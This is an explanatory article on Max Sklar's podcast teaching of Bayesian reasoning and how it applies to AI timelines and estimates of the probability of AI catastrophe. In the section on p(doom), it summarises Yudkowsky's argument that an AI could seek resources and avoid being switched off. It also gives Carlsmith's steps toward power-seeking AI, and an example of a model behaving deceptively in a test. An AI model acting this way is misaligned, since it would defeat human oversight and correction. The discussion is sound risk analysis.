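# Max Sklar's Bayesian reasoning about AI forecasts and the probability of doom

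## Who Max Sklar is and how he teaches Bayesian reasoning

Max Sklar is a machine learning engineer in New York who hosts The Local Maximum, a podcast about technology, mathematics and AI. Since 2018 he has used the show to teach Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in, and to discuss where AI is heading. Both subjects bear on p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact outcome and time span vary by speaker. This probability is a belief about something that has never happened, and Bayesian inference is the best-known account of how evidence should change such a belief.

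Sklar studied computer science at Yale and earned a master's degree in information systems at New York University in 2011. That May he joined Foursquare, whose app let people check in at bars and restaurants and find new ones. According to his curriculum vitae (Sklar, 2018), he built the first version of the app's venue ratings in 2012 and devised an algorithm in 2017 to estimate how well an advertisement brings people into a shop. He taught data structures at NYU from 2010 to 2013 and a course on Bayesian thinking in Lviv, Ukraine, in 2019. More recently he returned to teaching and joined Hopscotch Labs, where Foursquare's co-founder Dennis Crowley is building BeeBot. *From Dodgeball to BeeBot* (NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 2026) describes BeeBot as an AI companion that talks through headphones about what is going on nearby.

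Sklar announced his podcast, *The Local Maximum*, on 6 February 2018 and promised that Bayesian inference would be a recurring theme (Sklar 2018). His guest on episode 0 was his friend Aaron Bell, who trained as an aerospace engineer and became the show's co-host. In episode 328, released on 1 September 2025, the two discuss restarting after a hiatus. It appears to be the most recent episode, and Play Podcasts' *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar* still listed it as the newest nine months later.

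### Bayes' theorem and the Hawaii missile alert

On another programmers' podcast, in Talk Python to Me's *Bayesian foundations* (2019), Sklar calls Bayesian inference "a quantification of the scientific method". A person writes down a current belief as a probability, receives some data, and gets back a revised belief in the same form. The prior is the probability the person gives a claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given claim is true. The posterior is the probability of the claim once the person has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' theorem connects them, most simply when written in odds:

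$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

H is the claim, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%.)

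The usual textbook version of Bayes' rule has a denominator, the overall probability of the evidence, which is the same for every hypothesis and drops out when hypotheses are compared. In *Episode 263* of The Local Maximum, Sklar tells Bell about a paper he has written that starts from ratios between probabilities, where the standard axioms start from absolute probabilities. Suppose A has twice the probability of B, and B has three times that of C. A must then have six times the probability of C, whatever the absolute figures are. Sklar's approach also preserves ratios that the standard one loses. If another event D climbs from 90% towards certainty while A stays twice as likely as B, the standard account ends with A and B both at zero and no ratio between them. Sklar tells Bell that the result is no great theorem. When Bell asks whether it would help on Metaculus, a site where people post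 probability forecasts, Sklar suggests off the cuff that forecasters could estimate how likely a hard-to-estimate event is relative to a related one.

His standard teaching example is a fire alarm. On Talk Python to Me, he puts the prior for a fire in the building today at 1 in 100,000 and assumes that a real fire would almost certainly set off the alarm. He guesses that a false alarm happens on 1 day in 1,000, or even 1 in 100 in some buildings. He doesn't calculate the resulting probability of a fire when the alarm sounds, which is about 1% with the lower false-alarm rate and about 0.1% with the higher one.

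In the same interview, Sklar says the Hawaii alert was the fire alarm on a bigger scale. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent out a warning of an inbound ballistic missile. The warning ended with the words "This is not a drill," according to Very Special Episodes' *This Is Not a Drill*. Sklar discussed the case with Bell in episode 1, along with medical diagnosis and conspiracy theories. The numbers below are illustrative and not his, but the layout suits his method, since The Local Maximum offers listeners a cheat sheet for solving small Bayesian problems with a table.

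| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of an alert | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack today | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.000009 | about 8% |
| No attack today | 99,999 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 92% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the two. The same calculation can be done with odds. The alert is 9,000 times more probable if an attack is under way than if one isn't, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 9,000 gives roughly 9 to 100. An attack is therefore still improbable after the alert, even though the alert is very strong evidence for one.

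Sklar separates what to believe from what to do. Even if the probability of a fire after an alarm is only eight percent, he thinks people should check on it or leave the building, because doing so takes little effort and ignoring a real fire could kill someone. He treats the low posterior as a reason not to panic. The same reasoning applies to taking shelter in Hawaii.

The answer is also only as reliable as its inputs. If the prior for an attack is 1 in 10,000, the posterior rises to 47%. With the original prior but false alerts on 1 day in 1,000, it falls below 1%. A resident could not have looked up either figure that morning. Michael Kennedy, who hosts Talk Python to Me, recalled reading that tests and real alerts looked almost identical on the operator's screen. Anyone who had known that beforehand would have expected more false alerts and believed this one less.

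The resident's posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Suppose the radio is playing ordinary programmes, and the resident judges this ten times more probable on a day without an attack than on a day with one, whether or not there has been an alert. The odds of an attack drop from 9 in 100 to 0.9 in 100, a probability of just under 1%.

### Where priors come from, and when they stop mattering

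Sklar takes an engineer's approach to choosing priors. Foursquare had to rate restaurants with very few reviews, so he needed a starting belief about a restaurant before anyone had reviewed it. As he explains on Talk Python to Me, he estimated it from all the other restaurants, using a fast program he wrote. The program uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about proportions, such as the shares of good and bad reviews.

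Suppose, again using round numbers that are not his, that the other restaurants justify a prior equivalent to ten imaginary reviews, eight good and two bad. If a new restaurant's first real review is bad, its raw record is 0% good, but the estimate is 8 out of 11, or 73%. If it reaches 100 real reviews, 40 of them good, the estimate becomes 48 out of 110, or 44%, close to the raw 40%.

Other priors rest on less evidence. Sklar mentions insurers who wanted the probability that two commercial planes would collide, at a time when this had never happened. They couldn't run repeated trials, so they relied on expert judgement. He also accepts that someone who has been through a bad fire may reasonably start with a higher prior than the rest of an office. These sources differ a great deal in quality. Anyone can inspect a few thousand restaurants, but an expert's estimate for an event that has never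 happened is much harder to check. A p(doom) is closer to the plane collision estimate.

In *Episode 267* of The Local Maximum, Aubrey Clayton, a mathematical researcher who wrote *Bernoulli's Fallacy*, gave Sklar a more philosophical answer to the objection that priors are personal and introduce bias. Clayton traces the objection to frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens and so leaves no room for a prior. If probability means degree of confidence, then a prior expresses the information a person already has about the world and the experiment. This is a good account of what a prior is, but it helps less with choosing one, since two people can share the same information and still disagree about the number it warrants.

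Sklar then raised the usual reassurance that people can start from different priors and, under certain circumstances, reach very similar conclusions from the same data. Clayton agreed that the choice of prior matters less with enough data. To see why in odds form, suppose one person starts at even odds on a claim and another at 1 to 1,000 against, and both agree that each new independent observation is twice as probable if the claim is true. After ten observations, the first is at 99.9% and the second at about 51%. After twenty, both are above 99.9%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 1,000, as they always will, but the difference no longer matters in practice.

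Clayton cautioned that people are nearly always somewhere in the middle, with data that favour a conclusion without settling it, so the prior still matters. He also found it ironic that frequentists cite the same convergence as grounds for leaving priors out. Sklar added that rival hypotheses can be so alike that even a lot of data cannot separate them. If each observation in the example above favoured the claim by only 1%, it would take about 700 of them to overcome the sceptic's starting odds of a thousand to one. Convergence also requires the two people to agree on the Bayes factors. If they take the same observation as evidence for opposite conclusions, more data can increase their disagreement.

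A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Sklar had a similar problem at Foursquare, with a model that sorted people into groups and predicted who would visit a shop. For some groups it predicted a 0% chance of a visit, and then somebody visited. The scoring rule should have given that prediction an infinite penalty, but the software turned the infinity into a zero, so the worst possible forecast got the best score. Sklar says his team took embarrassingly long to find out why the model looked so good.

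### Clayton's argument that the data alone cannot decide

In the episode, Clayton mainly discussed an error he attributes to Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory. The error is the belief that one can judge a hypothesis using only the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, which means using likelihoods without priors. Clayton sees the same reasoning in significance testing, the standard method in published science, where a researcher rejects a hypothesis because the data would be very improbable if it were true. He partly blames the method for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results do not reappear when someone repeats the experiment.

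His example from the courts is Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two children died in infancy a few years apart. A jury convicted her of murdering them, and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003. A key argument at the trial was that, if she were innocent, the chance of two such deaths was 1 in 73 million. But the jury needed to know the chance that she was innocent, given that two children had died. It is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two of her infants, and Clayton argues that the jurors had to compare these two very unlikely explanations. If, purely for illustration, such double murders happened in 1 family in 500 million, the odds would favour innocence by about seven to one, even if the 73 million figure were correct.

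Sklar asked whether the only problem was ignoring the improbability of guilt, or whether the figure also treated the two deaths as independent events. This was a good question because whatever puts one child in a family at risk may also endanger the next, in which case multiplying two separate risks makes a double death look rarer than it is. Clayton replied that the argument contained many mistakes, and that the one he cared about was the missing prior.

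A tiny likelihood counts against a hypothesis only when a rival hypothesis explains the evidence better. Sklar brought up a lottery example from one of Clayton's talks, which he thought made this point clearest. A person who buys a ticket is extremely unlikely to win, so by the logic of the trial, one should doubt that a lottery winner bought a ticket. But as Sklar pointed out, the chance of winning without a ticket is zero, so nobody would doubt it.

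At the end of the episode, Clayton urged people to be more Bayesian, and Sklar gave this his "wholehearted endorsement". But Sklar is gentler than Clayton about frequentist methods. When asked whether there are good reasons for the standard methods, Clayton said there are reasons, but he wouldn't call them good. On Talk Python to Me, Sklar had said that frequentists have very good methods, and that p-values, the numbers that significance tests produce, work when people use them properly, though most people don't. He also told Kennedy that one shouldn't make everything probabilistic, because doing so has drawbacks.

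Earlier in the episode, Sklar had asked Clayton about the uniform prior, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. With equal priors, the prior odds are 1 and drop out of the formula, leaving only the likelihoods. Someone who ignores priors therefore gets the same numbers as a Bayesian who assumes a uniform prior. This is sometimes harmless, and Clayton thinks the uniform prior fairly described what early statisticians knew when they sampled populations. In the Hawaii example, however, a 50% prior probability of an attack would give a badly misleading posterior of 99.99% after the alert.

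Sklar recognised the habit from machine learning, his own field, where engineers often look for the model that makes the data most probable. He asked Clayton whether this also assumes a uniform prior without stating it, and Clayton said it did. Sklar then suggested that the fallacy lies in leaving a uniform prior unstated rather than in using one, so people who use one should say so and justify it. Clayton accepted this.

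Justifying it can be harder than it sounds because the starting probability depends on how the possibilities are divided, a problem neither of them raised. Equal shares for "attack" and "no attack" put the attack at 50%. But if "no attack" is split into three causes of a false alert (operator error, a software fault and a hacker) and all four possibilities get equal shares, the attack starts at 25%, though nobody has learned anything about missiles.

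## What Sklar has said about AI progress and timelines

While he worked at Foursquare, Sklar wrote in an introduction to The Local Maximum that the world was on the cusp of big changes, which he expected to come from automated cars and trucks and from cryptocurrencies. He thought AI was still narrow, meaning that each system could do only one kind of task, although he called it "really really smart". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, would match people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and forecasts of its arrival depend heavily on which one the forecaster uses.

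OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Sklar and Bell discussed its possible uses in episode 255. They asked ChatGPT for an amusing title and got "AI's Got Chat", which, according to the notes from The Local Maximum, doesn't entirely make sense. In episode 260, they opened 2023 with short-, medium- and long-term predictions about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and self-driving cars.

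Sklar covered OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, in episode 270, which Podm8 dates to 21 March 2023. The episode's title begins "Exciting and Terrifying", but this may not describe GPT-4, since that week's news also included a run on Silicon Valley Bank. A week later he interviewed Adam Kane of ASML, which makes machines for printing circuits onto chips. They talked about the law of accelerating returns, which Sklar and Bell discussed at greater length the following year. Episode 273, *Stop Making AI Boring*, followed on 12 April.

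### The OpenAI crisis and the Q* rumour

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Chartable, Sklar considered three explanations in episode 304 of The Local Maximum, released on 21 November: a dispute about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), a clash of personalities, or an odd system of corporate governance. Altman was back by early December. In episode 306, *Spotify Shrinks, OpenAI Returns, and Household Robots Emerge*, Sklar leaned towards office politics, though he said nobody outside knew for sure. He relied on a Business Insider report that Altman had tried to replace a director, Helen Toner, after she co-wrote a paper critical of OpenAI. Some directors felt that Altman had misrepresented their views to one another.

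According to a more dramatic rumour, OpenAI had built a system called Q* that amounted to AGI, and the board had panicked. Sklar didn't believe it. He had read in MIT Technology Review that Q* was a model for mathematics, which he said was "hardly" AGI. He also quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who had summed up OpenAI's history as "more and more hype about less and less". Sklar only partly agreed. He thought people always embellish, but OpenAI had still made an incredible product.

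This is sound Bayesian reasoning, although Sklar didn't present it as such. If people at an AI company tend to exaggerate, a rumour of AGI is likely to circulate whether or not they have built it. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, so the rumour should hardly change anyone's mind.

Sklar was much more willing to make predictions about mathematics. He had taken a class at NYU in automated deduction, the use of programs to prove theorems. He said that algorithms can do a lot of mathematics, but that randomly searching for true statements has limits, and the hardest proofs take creativity, planning and intuition. He thought large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would be "great collaborators" in this work. He also believed that AI would solve a series of problems that humans can't, "probably very soon", adding that very soon in mathematics means 20 years.

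He didn't expect most of these solutions to have practical uses for quite a while. He suggested the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as a possible exception. He admitted he didn't know what a proof would be good for, and hoped it wouldn't break the encryption that banks and governments depend on.

### How far his claims can be checked

Shortly before the OpenAI crisis, Sklar and Bell recorded an episode reviewing the best and worst predictions from their past retreats. The claims in episode 306 are now three years old, and some are much easier to check than others.

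The prediction about mathematics comes closest to having a date, but it depends on what he meant by 20 years. If he meant an outer limit, AI has until the end of 2043 to solve a string of hard problems, and an earlier success would confirm the prediction. If he meant that the results were about 20 years away, an early success would support his view of what AI can do but count against his timing. The claim that humans can't solve these problems is harder to test, because once an AI has solved one, nobody can find out whether people would have managed it eventually.

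A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't break encryption by itself. Many algorithms in number theory rely on the hypothesis being true, but a codebreaker could run them without a proof. The danger Sklar had in mind would have to come from new methods found on the way to a proof.

Sklar also said in episode 306 that OpenAI seemed to have "a pretty strong lead", though it would probably not own AI entirely. His main reasons were that people were getting addicted to ChatGPT, and that a business that has built its software on one company's model needs a very good reason to switch. A rival with an equally good model would therefore not be enough to prove him wrong, so a better test is whether OpenAI's customers leave.

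Sklar's prediction about household robots is his vaguest, because he gave no date by which it could be judged. He recalled expecting in 2003 that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, would be super smart by 2013, but it was pretty much the same in 2013 and again in 2023. Even so, he suggested that robot butlers were perhaps coming "very soon", citing the 81% success rate of Dobb-E, a new robot from researchers at NYU and Meta, in tests in real homes. That rate is impressive for research but too low for a butler. If each chore succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete ten in a row only about 12% of the time. The Roomba's lack of progress over twenty years would also justify a lower prior than Sklar seems to have used.

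### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

In episode 306, in late 2023, Sklar wondered what the world would be like by 2030, with all of this technology having matured. Episode 314, in February 2024, covered AI video, the growing amount of text that a model can take in at once, and whether AI will replace us. That August, he and Bell spent two episodes on the much more definite forecasts of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

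They were discussing Kurzweil's new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Play Podcasts, episode 323 was about the prospect of AGI by the end of the decade and a singularity by 2045. In episode 324 they discussed in more detail the law of accelerating returns and some of the technologies Kurzweil expects. One is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. Another is computronium, a hypothetical material arranged to do as much computing as physics allows.

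Kurzweil's law holds that technological progress is exponential because people use each generation of technology to build the next. His main evidence is the price of computing. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript* he says that hardware improvements alone let the same money buy 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939. That is 56 doublings, or one about every 18 months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, is part of this longer trend. Kurzweil adds that better software can multiply the gain by millions on some tasks.

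Kurzweil derives two dates from this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast for 2029, a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do", which is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, and he calls this the singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. An exponential curve has no such point and stays finite on every date, so 2045 is just the year in which Kurzweil expects progress to pass a threshold that he chose.

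The threshold of a billionfold increase would also be hard to reach by 2045 if hardware doubled every 18 months. Suppose that a machine matches a person in 2029 and that intelligence grows in proportion to the computation a dollar buys. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings. Hardware would provide about 11 of them by 2045, an increase of about 1,600 times, and would not reach 30 until about 2074. Kurzweil's date therefore requires much faster hardware progress, very large gains from software, or far more spending on computers, so someone could accept his history of computing and still doubt the date.

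*Machines of Loving Grace* also reports that Kurzweil regards the singularity as inevitable. A Bayesian should object to this even if the date is right, because evidence can't change a probability of 100%, just as it can't change a prior of zero.

The show's summaries of the two episodes don't record whether Sklar or Bell accepts either date. Sklar's comments about Q* the previous December don't settle the question, because someone can deny that a system built in 2023 is AGI and still expect AGI by 2029. The two discussed Kurzweil's book again in episode 328, in September 2025, during a conversation about reading habits and whether books are still worth reading in the AI era.

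The 2029 deadline has not passed, and Kurzweil's wording makes it hard to meet. If "everything" is taken literally, a single task that some person can do and the AI can't would refute the forecast.

### When progress should change a forecast

When an impressive model comes out, it is natural to bring one's forecast of AGI forward. But this only makes sense to the extent that the model was a surprise. Bayes' theorem implies that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

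$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and an 80% chance that a much better model will appear this year. If the model's appearance would raise the AGI forecast to 34%, its absence must lower it to 14%, because 0.8 × 34% plus 0.2 × 14% is 30%. The forecast therefore changes less if the expected model appears than if it doesn't. If the forecaster instead jumps to 60% when the model appears, the forecasts are inconsistent, because 0.8 × 60% is 48%, which is already more than the original 30%. Either the original forecast should have been at least 48%, or the forecaster wasn't 80% sure that the model was coming.

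Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applies this rule to fears about AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. He points out that it also limits how often a person's probability can rise a lot. Someone who gives a claim a 1% probability can't think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever giving it 10%. If the chance were higher, those futures alone would bring the average above 1%.

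Carlsmith admits breaking the rule himself. He had expected systems roughly like ChatGPT and had included a public "wake up" to AI in a model he built with a colleague, but he still became more worried when these things happened. He explains that he had understood the idea in the abstract but hadn't believed it at a gut level. He recommends imagining future systems in concrete detail so that the reaction comes earlier. He also warns against applying the mathematics too confidently to how people actually think.

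One of his examples is a sceptic who sees a future model solve the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. The rule applies even if the sceptic thinks this unlikely. If the sceptic gives it a 1 in 10 chance and would raise a forecast to 50% after seeing it, the forecast must already be at least 5%.

A forecast that never changes is harder to judge. Kurzweil has kept repeating his 2029 date, as a forecaster should when everything goes as expected, but someone who ignored the evidence would also keep repeating it. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know in advance what would have made him change the date.

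Sklar said in 2023 that AI would solve some of the toughest problems in mathematics. A proof by AI should therefore barely change his view of whether AI can solve such problems, but an early proof could change his view of how fast AI is improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had considered two views. On the slow view, the first such proof was equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, so it had a 15% chance of coming within three. On the fast view, that chance was 60%. A proof within three years is four times as probable on the fast view, so if he initially gave that view a 20% probability, seeing one should raise it to 50%.

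It is less clear how much such a proof should affect his view of AGI, because two of his remarks in episode 306 are hard to reconcile. He said that a mathematical system was hardly AGI, which suggests that success in mathematics is weak evidence of general intelligence. But he also said that the hardest proofs require creativity, planning and intuition. If an AI helps to find one of those proofs, either it has some of the abilities that people usually expect of a general intelligence, or the hardest proofs need less creativity than he thought.

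## How Sklar treats the probability of AI catastrophe

Sklar has discussed whether AI could destroy humanity, but he doesn't seem to have published a p(doom) of his own. Two episodes from 2023 address the subject most directly. Episode 268, *Pascal's Mugging, Doomsday Clocks, and the AGI Debate*, is from 7 March, according to Podm8. In episode 288, released on 25 July, Sklar and Bell discussed the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and some AI researchers about "existential threats" and, according to the notes from The Local Maximum, ended with some predictions. Neither episode seems to have a public transcript, and the notes don't include the predictions.

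Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, has argued for about two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He reasons that developers train a system without being able to choose or fully inspect the goals it ends up with. Whatever those goals are, the system could pursue them better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. If it were also much more capable than people, it would win any conflict with them, and humanity would get no second attempt.

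Sklar responded briefly to a similar warning in episode 306 of The Local Maximum, when he covered the Q* rumour. He read a Medium passage reporting that some researchers had told OpenAI's board the system "could threaten humanity if not properly managed". He pointed out that the article came out of speculation during the company's turmoil. He didn't say whether a more powerful system could be dangerous, and he didn't assign a probability to the warning.

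He was blunter about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in February 2022 that AI might already be slightly conscious. Sklar called the idea ridiculous and wondered if Sutskever was stoking hype, but added that Sutskever obviously knew how to build the technology and had done incredible work. People who are very good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at predicting what it will do to the world, which matters for p(doom).

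### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates a decision. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. The mugging replaces the infinite reward with a finite but vast one. In Daniel Speyer's version, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a mugger demands five dollars and claims, without evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen otherwise.

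Suppose the mugger says the five dollars will save a trillion lives, and the victim thinks there is a 1 in 10 billion chance that this is true. Multiplying the two gives 100 expected lives, so paying seems well worth it, but almost everyone would still refuse.

The victim could assign a lower probability to a promise this large, but the mugger can always promise more. If he promises a thousand times as many lives and the victim cuts the probability to a tenth, the offer is worth 10,000 expected lives. To offset the larger promise, the victim would have to cut the probability at least a thousandfold. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that the usual formal methods of assigning probabilities don't guarantee that the probability will fall this fast.

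The economist Robin Hanson has suggested why the prior should shrink that fast. If the fate of a trillion people rests on one person's choice, only about one person in a trillion can be the one who chooses. Anyone who seems to be in that position should therefore start with odds of about a trillion to one against it. Another solution is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, but Speyer notes that this has its own problems. For example, near the cap, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing.

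Critics sometimes say that people who worry about AI are giving in to a Pascal's mugging, basing their decisions on a minuscule probability of catastrophe. Episode 268's title doesn't show whether Sklar agrees. The usual reply is that people who worry about AI don't think the probability is tiny. For example, Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts it at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*.

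Even much lower estimates are far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. A 0.38% chance of extinction is about 1 in 260, or roughly 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. People routinely act on risks of about this size, such as the 0.1% to 1% chance of a real fire in Sklar's alarm example.

But the reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because a decision depends on how much an action would reduce the risk. Someone could put p(doom) at 50% and still think a donation would lower it by only 1 in 10 billion. Counting only people alive today, that reduction is worth 0.8 of a life, which may be a good use of the money and involves no paradox. If the donor also counts trillions of possible future people, the same reduction is worth hundreds or thousands of lives. The case for donating then depends mostly on the vast payoff again, however high p(doom) is.

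Cory Doctorow writes in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He regards worry about AI becoming intelligent as at best a distraction and at worst a marketing ploy. For someone this sceptical, AI catastrophe might really be like the mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging. Whether the comparison fits therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is what the two sides disagree about.

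If AI companies' warnings are marketing that they would issue whether or not their products were dangerous, those warnings, like the Q* rumour, should barely change anyone's probability of catastrophe in either direction.

### Doomsday clocks

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started the best-known doomsday clock in 1947, before the argument about AI began, to show how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. When Sklar released episode 268, the clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. *Who do you believe about the end of the world?* (2026) lists nuclear tensions, climate change and the rise of autocracy among the reasons.

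In *Doomsday Clock*, Shapira asks Daniel Holz, a physicist who works with the Bulletin, why the people who set the clock don't treat rogue AI as the most urgent threat. Shapira also cites the Bulletin's then chief executive, who said of AI in 2024 that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential."

The Doomsday Clock is hard to argue about in Bayesian terms because its setting isn't a probability. It covers several different disasters, has no end date, and can't be checked against events. A move from 89 seconds to 85 shows that the experts are more worried, but not whether they think the danger has grown by a twentieth or doubled. A p(doom) with a stated outcome and deadline is at least precise enough for people to dispute.

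### How much of a p(doom) is the prior

Two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still have very different values of p(doom). Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 20%. A new model then behaves deceptively in a test, and both judge this three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first person moves to about 0.3% and the second to about 43%. To get from 0.1% to 43%, the first person would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 750.

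In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of sceptics gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while a group of worried experts gave 20%. The two groups spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for near-term events that would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other.

A forecaster can get past a bare prior by breaking the catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of system by then, an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. He then estimated the chances that some systems would seek power in damaging ways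 (65%), that this would end in humanity losing power permanently (40%), and that the loss would be a catastrophe (95%). Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps happening, and multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Giving each step its own probability lets a reader see exactly where they disagree, but the product is very sensitive to the inputs. If all six steps had a probability of 80%, the product would be 26%, and at 90% it would be 53%. Few people can say whether their confidence in such claims is 80% or 90%. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the product, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. The list may also omit other routes to the same catastrophe, which would make the product too low.

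### The figures, from 2022 to 2026

The most systematic early figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and rewarded them for both forecasting and persuading one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave between 3% and 4%. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, so these figures are weak evidence of what the same people would answer now.

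More recent figures come mostly from individuals, many of them known for being worried, so they don't show what a typical expert thinks. In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, a range quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*. That could include disasters that most people survive, so the range isn't comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

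The time span matters just as much. Justin Helps, who makes the science channel Primer, tells Shapira in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover* that he puts p(doom) at 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040. If the world reaches 2040 unharmed, his figure for 2100 should fall only to about 68%, because he already gave that outcome a 95% chance. Fourteen quiet years would therefore not prove him wrong.

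In 2026 Shapira put the probability of doom at 50%, with a 10% chance for the next year alone. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the cumulative risk would pass 50% within seven years, so his two numbers are consistent only if the 50% covers a fairly short period or he expects the annual risk to decline. Michael Ellsberg, whose father Daniel leaked the Pentagon Papers, gives a higher figure of 99% in Shapira's *Facing AI Doom*. Setting aside differences of definition, moving from Ellsberg's estimate to the superforecasters' 0.38% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 26,000 in favour of survival.

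*Varieties of Doom* argues that the word "doom" covers too much because it refers to a distribution of outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse. According to the essay, people slide between these meanings, which makes them appear to agree more than they do. The essay also argues that debates rarely change anyone's mind because a person who stops believing in one kind of doom transfers the same anxiety to another. Giving each outcome a separate probability would make this shift easier to notice.

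### Whether governments should use the numbers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused extinction and no past event is similar enough. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which they think people are presenting with more precision than it deserves.

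Forecasters' track records don't solve this, in their view, because skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events. Skill at forecasting rare events is also extremely hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent disasters, when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if the 1% estimate were right, so the result favours the lower figure by a factor of less than three, which leaves it unclear whether the forecaster was exaggerating the danger a hundredfold.

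A bet is another common way to test whether people believe the probabilities they state, but nobody can collect winnings after an extinction, so the worried person has to receive the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The bet shows some willingness to back a belief, but its terms also depend on how much each of them values having money now.

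Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once. In *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he argues that a probability is a convenient way to say how likely one thinks something is, and doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. Someone can reasonably give 50% for heads on a fair coin and on a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. The alternative is usually a word such as "unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 30% and another 1%. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* adds that people can track whose probabilities turn out better over time, which they can't do with vague claims. Shapira puts this into practice by asking guests for their p(doom) and giving his own.

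These positions are more compatible than they look. Alexander's argument justifies stating a number to report what someone believes, but it doesn't show that a government should put that number into a cost-benefit calculation, where it would be treated like a measured accident rate. Suppose a law would halve the risk of extinction. If the risk is 0.38%, the law would save about 15 million expected lives, and if it is 20%, about 800 million. Even the lower result could justify a very expensive law. Kapoor and Narayanan object that the 0.38% has no firm basis either and could be far too high or too low.

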